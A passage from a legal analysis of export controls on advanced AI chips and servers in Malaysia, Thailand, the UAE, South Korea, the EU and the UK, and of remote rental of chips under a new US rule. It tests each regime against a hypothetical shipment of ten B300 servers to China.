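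Lawyers are less sure how widely the notification requirement applies. Rahmat Lim & Partners read section 12 and the directive as requiring notification only where there may be a connection with weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* leaves open how strictly the ministry will treat sales to Chinese technology companies for other purposes.

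A prosecutor could argue that the directive itself gives exporters the missing knowledge. Section 12 applies when the authorities have informed a person that an item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity, and the directive describes advanced AI chips as items that may be used for one. On this argument, the ministry has informed every exporter about every such chip.

The argument has two weaknesses. The Act already defines an unlisted item as one that may be used in a restricted activity. If that possibility were enough, the separate test of what the exporter knows would be redundant. The directive also repeats that test, limiting the duty to people who know or have reasonable grounds to suspect such a use. A guideline cannot create a crime that the statute does not contain. The better reading is that an ordinary commercial shipment falls outside section 12.

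Malaysia's explanation of the measure to other governments supports the narrower reading. The World Trade Organization's export-restriction record, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), shows that Malaysia justified the measure partly under Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns weapons of mass destruction. But the same record describes the measure as "non-automatic licensing" for the export of advanced AI chips and does not mention any knowledge requirement.

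An exporter should submit the form anyway. It costs little compared with a seized shipment, and no court appears to have decided the point.

### Penalties and settlements

The original Act set minimum penalties, which the 2017 amendment turned into maximums to make the law easier on trade. The ministry's guideline gives the current figures for unlisted items other than arms:

| | Intentional or with knowledge | Unintentional or without knowledge |
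|---|---|---|
| Individual | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both | Up to 5 years in prison, a fine of up to RM5 million, or both |
| Company | A fine of up to RM20 million | A fine of up to RM10 million |

The duty to notify arises only if the exporter was informed about, knew of or had reason to believe in the restricted use, so the right-hand column does not make every careless exporter a criminal. Once the duty arises, whether the exporter also knew that shipping without a permit was unlawful affects only the maximum sentence.

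At the prices and margins in the Keelung case, ten B300 servers would be worth about RM13 million and earn the smuggler roughly RM11 million. The maximum fine for a company would be almost twice that profit. However, Malaysia does not link the fine to the value of the goods, so the deterrent weakens as shipments grow. For a consignment worth RM50 million, the maximum is only 40 per cent of the value.

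The 2017 amendment also lets officers settle certain offences for up to half the maximum fine, with the public prosecutor's written consent. A company could pay up to RM10 million this way if the settlement regulations cover the offence. Singapore's limit is far lower, at S$10,000.

### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers have seized AI servers at least twice in 2026. On 5 June they found 72 servers, worth about RM52.9 million, in a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components", and officers believed the servers were going to another Asian country. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that customs opened the investigation under section 12.

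On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the same zone. They were in transit from one Asian country to another without the required permit, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They were worth about RM49.5 million, more than twice as much per server as those seized in June. Customs linked the two shipments to a network behind at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

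Customs called in a freight forwarder in June and a Malaysian firm in October to help with the investigations, but these reports mention no charges. If prosecutors bring a case under section 12, a court may have to decide whether the ministry's broad reading is correct. A charge over the false descriptions would be safer for prosecutors because it would not depend on that reading. The ministry warned in a statement, covered by The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026), that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967.

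The authorities can also keep goods from reaching the buyer without winning a trial. The Strategic Trade Act gives officers wide powers to search and seize, and it allows goods to be forfeited even if no one is prosecuted. A smuggler who forfeits 30 servers may lose more money than the fine would have taken.

### Why officials do not know where the chips are

Servers that enter Malaysia openly are harder to follow because the country requires no permit to import AI chips. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026). He had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers so that customs could check whether those buyers later shipped the equipment elsewhere.

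The problem is clearest in the case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Johari said on 12 November that if the company had bought chips for use in its own data centres, he could not see which law would justify an investigation, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was right about the Strategic Trade Act, which controls goods leaving or passing through Malaysia but not the use of servers there. The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country, and that it had never cleared the company.

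Since April 2025, three months before the notice, police have been using the Act to investigate possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Malaysia. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reported that home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail would not say whether police had found evidence or whether Megaspeed or Speedmatrix was a suspect. Megaspeed denies illicit trading.

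The government now plans to make data centres disclose how many graphics processors they import. Johari said the duty would apply only to processors under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. If the bill refers to American rules, a decision in Washington could change what Malaysian companies have to report. Copying the technical limits from the 2025 directive into the bill would avoid this. The disclosure should include serial numbers as well as a count.

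### The test shipment through Malaysia

Suppose the ten servers fly from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur instead of Tokyo, then to Hong Kong and the mainland. Since November the first leg has also needed an American licence, unless the American-parent exclusion applies. Assuming that no existing list entry covers the servers, the results under Malaysian export law would be:

| What happens | On the wording of section 12 | On the ministry's reading |
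|---|---|---|
| The servers change aircraft under a waybill from Taipei to Hong Kong for a commercial buyer | No duty to notify | Notification and a permit |
| A Malaysian company imports them and sends them to Hong Kong for the same buyer | No duty to notify | Notification and a permit |
| The exporter has reason to believe that the buyer works on missiles for nuclear warheads | Duty to notify; failure is an offence | The same |
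| A Malaysian company arranges a direct flight from Taiwan to Hong Kong | No duty to notify | No duty to notify |

The waybill matters less than in Japan or Singapore. Malaysia's definition of transit includes goods that leave on a different aircraft, whether or not they were unloaded, and the ministry applies the directive in free zones. The direct flight falls outside these controls because the goods never enter Malaysia and the Act's separate brokering rules cover only listed items.

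The 30-day period could also help investigators. If the servers are due to leave for Hong Kong on 3 March, notification is due by 1 February. On the ministry's reading, the person planning the shipment has already broken the rule when the crates reach Kuala Lumpur, so officers would not have to wait for an export or prove an attempt. Taiwan's present law and both of its proposals lack this advantage.

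The Act applies to people of any nationality and to offences committed abroad. An organiser in Taipei could therefore be liable for a shipment through Malaysia, though Malaysia would still have to obtain custody of that person.

In Malaysia too, the rule might be stricter for an older server than for the B300. An H100 server that exceeds the limit in 4A003 on the country's existing list is a strategic item and needs a permit under section 9, whatever the exporter believes about its use. The same applies to any server covered by the list's encryption entries.

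### A permit duty or a ban

Malaysia could remove most of the uncertainty by moving codes 3U090 and 4U090 to the strategic items list. The minister can do this by order, without a vote in Parliament. Exporting or transiting the ten servers without a permit would then be an offence under section 9, even if the buyer was an ordinary cloud company. The ministry said in July 2025 that it was considering this, but the chips were still unlisted in the WTO record a year later. *MITI directive on export transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*, by the law firm Donovan & Ho, also mentions amendments to the Act proposed for 2026. In November that year the ministry was still relying on the 2025 measure.

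A breach of this kind of permit requirement is easier to prove than a breach of a direct ban on exports to China. The prosecutor only has to show that the servers left without permission, while a ban requires proof that they were bound for China, which a smuggler can conceal by routing the sale through a company in Thailand or Japan. Permits also allow harmless shipments, such as a faulty server going back to its manufacturer. However, officials may approve a sale on the basis of false papers, and the seller can then show the permit in court. A ban leaves less room for this because nobody can approve a sale to China.

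Malaysian law already lets the minister designate a buyer as a "prohibited end-user", after which nobody may send it strategic or unlisted items through Malaysia. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the exporter believed about weapons. A designation could stop sales to a named Chinese company, but not to a new front company.

Listing the servers would probably place little burden on honest data-centre operators, since they import equipment and keep it. The burden would fall on traders, repair companies and freight forwarders. Officials would need enough staff to handle their applications quickly, and airlines would have to identify AI servers in transit.

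### Thailand

Thailand's main statute is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019. As in Malaysia, the law focuses on such weapons, so it is poorly suited to commercial AI servers. The Act probably does not cover an export of B300s to a Chinese cloud company unless Thailand has added its own list entry for AI chips or another entry covers the servers. An exporter in Bangkok should check the commerce ministry's current list for limits based on TPP.

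The largest alleged diversion through the region may have involved a Thai company. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that three people sent servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where others repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Bloomberg identified the unnamed buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Super Micro, and OBON could not be reached for comment.

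These American charges do not establish that anyone broke Thai export law. If the servers were not on the control list and the customers were commercial, Thai prosecutors would probably have to look for a false customs declaration or fraud. Unmarked boxes suggest that someone meant to hide the contents, but the offence would depend on what the exporter wrote on the export papers.

### Promises to Washington

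Governments in the region have made commitments to the United States that are easily mistaken for criminal law. Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement includes an article on alignment with American export controls. Legislators were still arguing about the agreement in November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). One asked whether Malaysia would have to follow new American sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. That question concerned a separate article on import restrictions, which the ministry says would require Malaysia to act only on shared concerns.

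Like Taiwan's agreement, this one does not by itself create an offence for a trader. In the same month the ministry repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. The government has also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve companies that Washington has blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026). An operator that ignored such an instruction would risk losing access to American chips, but prosecutors would need a Malaysian statute to charge anyone.

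The United Arab Emirates relies more on such assurances. In May 2025 its government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Private agreements add conditions. When Microsoft invested in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, the two companies gave both governments security assurances. Holland & Knight explain that approved Emirati companies now have easier access to advanced chips. These companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep the promises.

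The UAE's main federal export-control statute is a 2021 decree-law on goods subject to non-proliferation, which replaced an earlier law on strategic goods. To bring a criminal case under it, a prosecutor would have to show that the B300 is on the country's control list or that a catch-all covers the sale. If the catch-all covers only uses connected to weapons of mass destruction, it would again not apply to the commercial buyer in the test shipment.

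Suppose an approved company in Abu Dhabi receives the ten servers and sends them to Hong Kong. The US government could withdraw its approval and bring charges for an unlicensed re-export to China. The supplier could sue if the sales contract prohibited resale. But if the servers are not on any Emirati list, the buyer is commercial and the customs declaration is accurate, the company may not have committed an export offence in the Emirates, even if it broke its promises to the US government and the supplier.

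## South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom: controls built on military end use

An exporter in South Korea probably needs a permit to send a B300 server to any foreign buyer, because the Korean control list covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It is less clear whether the EU and UK lists cover the server. If they do not, the authorities there have to rely on controls triggered by military end use, which broadly means using goods to make weapons or, under some laws, to equip armed forces. A civilian cloud company in Shenzhen could usually buy the servers without triggering those controls.

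### South Korea's entries for chips and computers

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic items", meaning goods on the control list. The trade ministry added 21 items on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025), three months before Japan's chip entry took effect. Korea Pro's *South Korea boosts tech export restrictions, softens stance on Russia* (2025) reported that the additions included AI chips. Korea Pro expected little immediate effect on exports because the Korean industries concerned were at an early stage. That may be true of Korean-made chips, but a Seoul reseller also needs a permit to export imported Nvidia servers.

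The first chip entry covered only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In July 2026 the ministry proposed dropping the data-rate condition, as Japan had done in February. It planned for the change to take effect on 1 September, according to the Korean law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). Exporters should check the final text. The B300 exceeds both limits, so either version would cover the chips in the test shipment.

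The proposal also gives computers that contain such chips their own code, 4A507. A Korean prosecutor could therefore charge the export of a server directly, while a Japanese prosecutor would probably have to argue that exporting a server counts as exporting the chips inside it. The Japanese ministry's slides show no entry for computers with AI chips, although Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported that Japan's 2025 amendment covered them.

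Korea Pro linked the 2025 additions to multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Wassenaar cannot explain the AI chip entry because it has no such entry. BKL's broader description of the 2026 proposal also mentions "comparable multilateral cooperation", and the new Korean codes belong to a 500 series like the EU's. Since July 2024 the government has also had a legal basis for controls that follow no regime. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* reported in August 2025 that the government had not yet used this power. A defendant challenging the chip entry would probably start by asking which power the ministry had relied on.

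Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in chips such as the B300. The best-known restriction on it, however, is American: the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Korean chip exports to China fell by 31.8 per cent in the year to February 2025. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* (2025) attributed the fall to that rule, though changes in memory prices and demand could also have contributed. A trader who sends loose memory stacks from Korea to Shanghai may break American law, but commits a Korean export offence only if the Korean list or another Korean control covers them. BKL's summary of the 2026 changes includes no memory entry.

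### Korean rules on transit, brokering and suspected use

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act provides for transit, transshipment and brokering permits as well as export permits. A Seoul trader who buys servers in Taiwan and has them flown straight to Hong Kong may need a brokering permit, depending on the exceptions in the Act's enforcement decree. A trader in Tokyo or Singapore probably would not need one for the same deal. According to Chambers, Korean law generally applies to Korean citizens abroad, so a Korean citizen could not safely avoid it by working from Taipei.

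BKL explains that exporters previously accepted certain duties by signing an undertaking, and that the 2026 proposal would write those duties into the ministry's notice. An exporter must check who the buyer, recipient and end user are, and must stop and consult officials if doubts arise later. Suppose a Korean company sells servers to a Japanese customer, who later asks for consent to resell them in Hong Kong. The Korean company has to consult the authorities before agreeing. This duty does not bind the Japanese customer, who could resell the servers without asking.

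Korea controls goods that are not on the list through a catch-all called a situational permit. The law firm Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) defines the goods covered by the permit as those used, or at risk of being diverted, for weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Under that definition, an exporter could send a chip with a TPP of 5,900 to a Chinese retailer without a permit.

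Korea has made this control much stricter for Russia. The ministry's list of products that need a situational permit for Russia grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang, and includes ordinary goods such as construction machinery and batteries. For listed products, a prosecutor can focus on the product and its destination, and has much less need to investigate what the buyer did with it. On the ministry's revised classification form, exporters of catch-all goods choose from Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. China is not among the options, which suggests that officials do not use the control in this way for Chinese buyers, although a form cannot narrow the statute.

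### Korean penalties on paper and in court

The maximum sentence for exporting strategic items without a permit is five years in prison or a fine of three times their value. If the export was for weapons proliferation, the limits rise to seven years and five times the value. Companies can also be liable for what their employees do at work. For ten B300 servers, the ordinary maximum fine would be about US$9.5 million, the same as in Singapore.

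The 2022 text of the Act has separate articles on attempts and criminal negligence (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2022, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's law database). A prosecutor who wants to charge a careless freight forwarder, or stop servers at the airport, would need to check which offences those articles cover.

Korean courts have imposed sentences far below the maximum. In one case that Chambers describes, a man who exported military parachutes without permits, sometimes with false declarations, received a one-year suspended prison sentence and a fine of 20 million won (about US$14,000). In another, two people who left source code out of a permit application and took it to Vietnam on a hard drive paid fines of 5 million and 4 million won. These cases involved different goods and probably much smaller profits than a shipment of AI servers. But the law firm Yulchon's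 *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) finds that courts often impose suspended sentences or fines even for large unlicensed exports. A fine of US$14,000 would not deter a smuggler who expects to earn US$2.5 million from ten servers, so confiscating the proceeds may matter more.

Enforcement in South Korea is increasing. Yoon & Yang report that Korean customs detected 770.3 billion won of trade-security violations from January to May 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items made up just under a third of that value. Customs set up investigation units at Incheon, Busan and Seoul in December 2025, so some of the rise may reflect the extra investigators rather than more smuggling. The figures cover detected violations, whether or not they led to convictions.

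### The European Union's rules for listed and unlisted servers

The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) applies directly in every member state. Goods on its main list, Annex I, need a permit to leave the EU, whatever their destination. If the entry for advanced computing circuits in the 2025 update covers the B300 chip, an exporter in Rotterdam needs a permit to sell it to a civilian company in Shenzhen. If neither that entry nor any other covers the chip, the exporter needs a permit only if a catch-all control or a national list applies to the sale.

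Article 4 contains the main catch-all controls. As Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains, they apply to unlisted goods intended for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- use in military goods that someone exported without permission.

The exporter needs a permit once the national authority has informed it that the goods are or may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a permit. Member states can extend the duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

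Applying the second use to China raises two difficulties. The Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by "a decision or a common position" of the Council of the EU, or by certain other bodies. The European embargo on China comes from a political declaration, not a Council decision or common position. Heads of government made the declaration in Madrid in June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square killings.

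A prosecutor could answer that member states have since treated the embargo as binding. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ieroču tirdzniecības aizliegums*, a page on arms embargoes, reproduces the Madrid declaration and states that Latvia applies it through a 2008 common position and national rules. The defence would reply that the common position sets general criteria for arms exports to all countries and did not impose the embargo on China. The defence's reading fits the wording of the definition better, and a court should be reluctant to extend that wording in a criminal case. Authorities in different member states could still reach different conclusions until the EU amends the definition or its Court of Justice interprets it.

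The Regulation also defines "military end use" narrowly. The term covers only building goods into military items; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such items; and using unfinished products in a factory that makes them. A tank designer who runs simulations on the servers may fall within the second category. An army unit that uses them to analyse drone footage may fall outside all three, because it is not developing, making or maintaining military items.

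The EU has a newer catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods, which researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, call perhaps the most significant change in the 2021 Regulation. It targets repression and human rights abuses rather than weapons. However, it covers only equipment specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose AI server does not qualify just because a police force might run facial recognition on it.

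### One member's list, another member's exports

Article 9 lets a member state control goods not listed in Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands began requiring permits for eight types of quantum technology in December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Netherlands to Control Exports of Quantum Technology Products Starting December*. The Netherlands could use the same power for AI servers if Annex I did not cover them.

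Article 10 allows other member states to rely on that national list but does not automatically bind them to it. Suppose the Dutch government lists B300 servers and the EU publishes the entry. A German exporter needs a permit only after German officials inform it that the servers may be intended for a use that raises security or human rights concerns. Without that notice, the exporter can ship the servers from Frankfurt even though a competitor in Rotterdam needs a permit. Most dual-use goods can also move freely between member states, so a smuggler has a reason to export from a country with a shorter list or less active officials.

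Article 10 is not limited to military concerns, so German officials could cite a wider threat to public security without proving that China is under an arms embargo within the meaning of Article 4. They would still need information about the shipment before it left.

### European transit and brokering

The Regulation treats re-exports as exports, which can include goods whose destination changes during transit. Suppose the ten servers arrive in Frankfurt from Taipei on a waybill to Brazil, and the forwarder changes the destination to Hong Kong. If the change requires an exit declaration to customs, the flight to Hong Kong is an export from the EU. The smuggler would need an export permit if Annex I covered the servers.

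If the waybill named Hong Kong from the start, the weaker transit rule in Article 7 would apply. Authorities can stop listed foreign goods that may be intended for one of the Article 4 uses, but the Regulation does not require a permit for every shipment. Article 6 controls brokering in a similar way. A Hamburg trader who arranges a direct sale from Taiwan to a commercial customer in Hong Kong would probably not need a permit, even if Annex I covered the servers. Member states can adopt stricter rules on both transit and brokering, so an investigator also has to check national law.

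### National penalties and the sanctions directive

The Regulation leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act generally allows up to five years in prison or a fine for deliberately exporting dual-use goods without a required permit. A careless exporter may face an administrative fine of up to €500,000. That fine would be well below the likely profit on ten servers worth US$3.2 million, though German authorities can also confiscate the proceeds.

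A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise breaches of EU sanctions, including serious negligence in the trade of some listed dual-use goods. It does not cover ordinary export permits. The directive would apply to sending servers to Russia in breach of EU sanctions, but normally not to selling the same servers to a cloud company in Shenzhen, because the EU has no general sanction on chips for China. It could apply to that sale if the EU had sanctioned the company, as it has some Chinese suppliers to Russia.

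### The United Kingdom's wider military test

Britain left the EU before the 2021 Regulation and kept an amended version of the previous regulation, together with its own Export Control Order 2008. However, *New dual use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, confirms that the EU's 2021 Regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland. Exporters there therefore have to use the EU list and the EU definition of military end use instead of the British versions.

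British law avoids the dispute over the Madrid declaration by listing embargoed destinations in a schedule to the 2008 Order. In May 2022 the government added China to the destinations subject to military end-use controls. It also widened the definition of military end use to include use by an embargoed country's armed forces, police or security services, or by organisations acting for them. British law therefore covers use by an army unit analysing drone footage, which EU law may not.

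The UK government's guidance, *UK arms embargo on mainland China and Hong Kong*, describes a partial embargo that covers certain military goods. Possible military use does not make AI servers military goods, so the embargo does not prohibit their sale. The embargo has applied fully to Hong Kong since July 2020, whereas Taiwan's restricted-area notice mentions only the mainland. A British prosecutor would therefore probably have less difficulty than a Taiwanese one with the Hong Kong leg of the test shipment.

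The British military end-use control requires a permit only after the government has notified the exporter. A London dealer who has received no notice does not breach it by selling unlisted servers to a civilian cloud company. The government could instead add AI chips and servers to the control list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Pillsbury expected Britain to follow the EU's new list entries.

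Deliberate evasion of UK export controls carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison and an unlimited fine. The Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 also contains an offence that requires no proof of intent and carries a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. British customs can settle cases for a payment instead of prosecuting. These penalties would be severe enough for the test shipment, but they do not apply to an export that needed no permit.

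### Whether a military end-use rule is enough

Assume that no list entry covers ten B300 servers and that their use has no connection with weapons of mass destruction. The two military end-use rules would probably produce these results:

| Buyer in mainland China | EU rule | British rule |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company with only commercial customers | No permit | No permit |
| A cloud company that rents some capacity to a tank designer | Possibly a permit, if China counts as embargoed and officials inform the exporter | Possibly a permit, if officials inform the exporter |
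| A tank designer | Probably a permit, on the same conditions | A permit, once officials inform the exporter |
| An army unit analysing drone footage | Probably no permit | A permit, once officials inform the exporter |

In South Korea all four sales would need a permit under the list.

One argument for the military test is that the authorities need only find that goods "may be" intended, in whole or in part, for a military use. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes that easier to argue, since a commercial data centre can serve an arms company without any hardware being moved. As in Japan, a prosecutor could also rely on the exporter having ignored a notice instead of proving the eventual use.

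The UK's military end-use control works only if officials find out about a sale in time. If they learn on Monday that a London dealer will send servers to Shenzhen on Friday, and that the buyer rents computing time to a tank designer, they can notify the dealer and stop the sale. If they learn on Saturday, the dealer has already exported unlisted goods without having received a notice, and evidence about the tank designer does not make the export an offence retroactively. A smuggler will also conceal the buyer. If the papers name a company in Malaysia, officials must discover that the real purchaser or destination is Chinese before they can apply the embargo test.

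Officials could try to solve this by sending notices about every Chinese cloud company on the ground that any of them might serve the military. That would turn an end-use control into a ban on exports to a whole industry, and an exporter could ask a court what evidence linked its own customer to a military use. Military-civil fusion is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence that ten particular servers will be put to military use.

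A military end-use rule is therefore not enough to cover the test shipment, because the buyer is commercial and the seller has received no notice. To cover it, a government needs to list the chips and the computers that contain them. It could limit the entry to China and a few other destinations, much as Korea's product list does for Russia, to avoid requiring permits for every destination. It would also have to extend its transit and brokering rules to listed servers bound for civilian buyers, because in the EU those rules would even then depend on a weapons-related or military use. The military test would remain useful for chips below the list's threshold when officials know of a particular buyer and can warn the exporter before the goods leave.

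## Remote use: when the chip stays put and the customer is abroad

A Chinese company can rent a B300 server from a data centre in Japan or Malaysia, send its programs and data over the internet, and download the results. The server stays at its declared address, so a prosecutor will find no export, re-export or transit.

Controls on technology probably do not cover remote use either. Laws such as Japan's FEFTA cover technology for designing, making or using listed goods, but the customer receives the output of its own calculations, such as a trained AI model, which is not information about how to build or run a B300. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning in its earlier advice on computing services, which WilmerHale quote, saying that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

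By contrast, a supplier needs an American licence to sell the servers, even to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. The Chinese company avoided being the buyer or recipient of the hardware by renting from an independent operator.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The best-documented case involves Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that used to specialise in data analytics and marketing. In July 2025 it signed a US$406 million contract with a large cloud provider and agreed to pay US$272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for a site near Osaka, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays a Financial Times report. A US$800 million contract for a site in Sydney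 followed. The Financial Times' sources identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese internet company.

Datasection has not confirmed this. Its chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

By May 2026, Datasection's software was running 20,180 graphics processors in Japan, Australia and Thailand, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). The company had also ordered 635 servers with 5,080 B300 processors for a data centre in Chiba, near Tokyo. Almost all its AI computing revenue came through a Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan, so an investigator who read only Datasection's customer list might see a Japanese company.

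The Financial Times reported a larger deal, in which Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in South-east Asia from the American company Oracle for five years, at an estimated cost of US$7 billion (*China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* notes that nobody had named the chips and that the low price suggested an older generation. Citing the Financial Times, it also names ByteDance and Alibaba as the biggest clients of the region's data centres.

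Renting can also be cheaper than smuggling. Datasection's Osaka contract works out to US$3.09 per chip per hour, so renting eighty B200s would cost about US$2.2 million a year. At the prices and margins in the Keelung case, ten smuggled B300 servers, which also contain eighty chips, would cost a Chinese buyer roughly US$6 million, excluding electricity and a building. The smuggled servers are newer and the buyer keeps them, but a company that can rent legally has much less reason to buy from smugglers.

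### The threshold of 12 million

The American rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict rental by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. Under its new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to Chinese customers. Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. The rule covers data centres anywhere, and customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

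In chips, the limit works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP of each | Chips needed to reach 12 million | Eight-chip servers that stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 94 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 27 |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure for the H100, about 750, citing TechCrunch. The 5,080 B300s ordered for Chiba have a combined TPP of about 274 million, almost 23 times the limit.

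TPP measures speed, and the limit does not appear to depend on how long the customer rents the chips. On that reading, access to 223 B300s for one day would exceed the limit, while access to 200 for five years would not.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers. If two unrelated companies each rent 150 B300s at the same site, each has access to 8.1 million TPP, but together they have 16.2 million. The National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access by "a company", while WilmerHale refers to "companies". A cautious operator would count the two customers together until the Bureau clarifies the point.

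Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's capacity between connected sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the calculation includes "linked data centers", which work as a unified whole to share resources, balance workloads or copy data. A Chinese company might still rent 27 B300 servers from each of twenty unconnected operators and stay within the limit at each. That would give it 4,320 chips, enough to answer questions from many users, but training one large model across them would be difficult because training requires fast connections between the chips.

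The wording also affects an operator's other customers. Once a data centre provides more than the limit to a Chinese company, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send the data centre additional advanced chips, even if they are for a Japanese hospital.

### What the supplier must ask

A supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the Bureau treats this as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it, the supplier is presumed under the rule to know of the prohibited use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

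This makes a civil case easier because officials can rely on an unanswered questionnaire instead of proving what the supplier believed. It helps less in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must still prove that the defendant wilfully broke the law.

Holland & Knight explain that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, so checking the name on the contract is not enough. For example, a supplier that rents 300 B300s to a Japanese software company needs a licence if it has reason to know that the company will use them to train a model ordered by a Shenzhen company. The rule is harder to apply to a developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers, one of them Chinese, because "providing" models could cover that sale too.

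The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content. A Chinese online shop could rent a thousand B300s to choose which shoes to show each visitor, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to the Bureau. The exception does not cover systems that include generative models, as The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes. The chips must also be used exclusively for the recommender system, so the shop would lose the exception by training a chatbot on them at night. Detecting that would require knowing what the chips were doing, which an ownership check would not reveal.

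Other exports that need a licence under this control do not qualify for the usual exceptions, and officials review applications case by case. The limit on Chinese customers applies even if the data centre is American-owned, although a site run by Oracle may avoid the separate destination requirement for Malaysia.

### Chips that are already installed

A control on supply would have little effect on data centres that already have their chips. The Bureau therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. Suppose an operator in Osaka has 500 B300s that serve Japanese customers, and in March 2027 it rents them all to a Chinese company. The chips do not move, but the operator needs an American licence for the change. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty.

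Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 has not changed their use, so it is hard to identify a transfer. The Vanguard USA reports that operators without a licence face future export restrictions. The threat of losing supply may secure compliance without a prosecution, because an AI data centre needs a steady supply of new chips.

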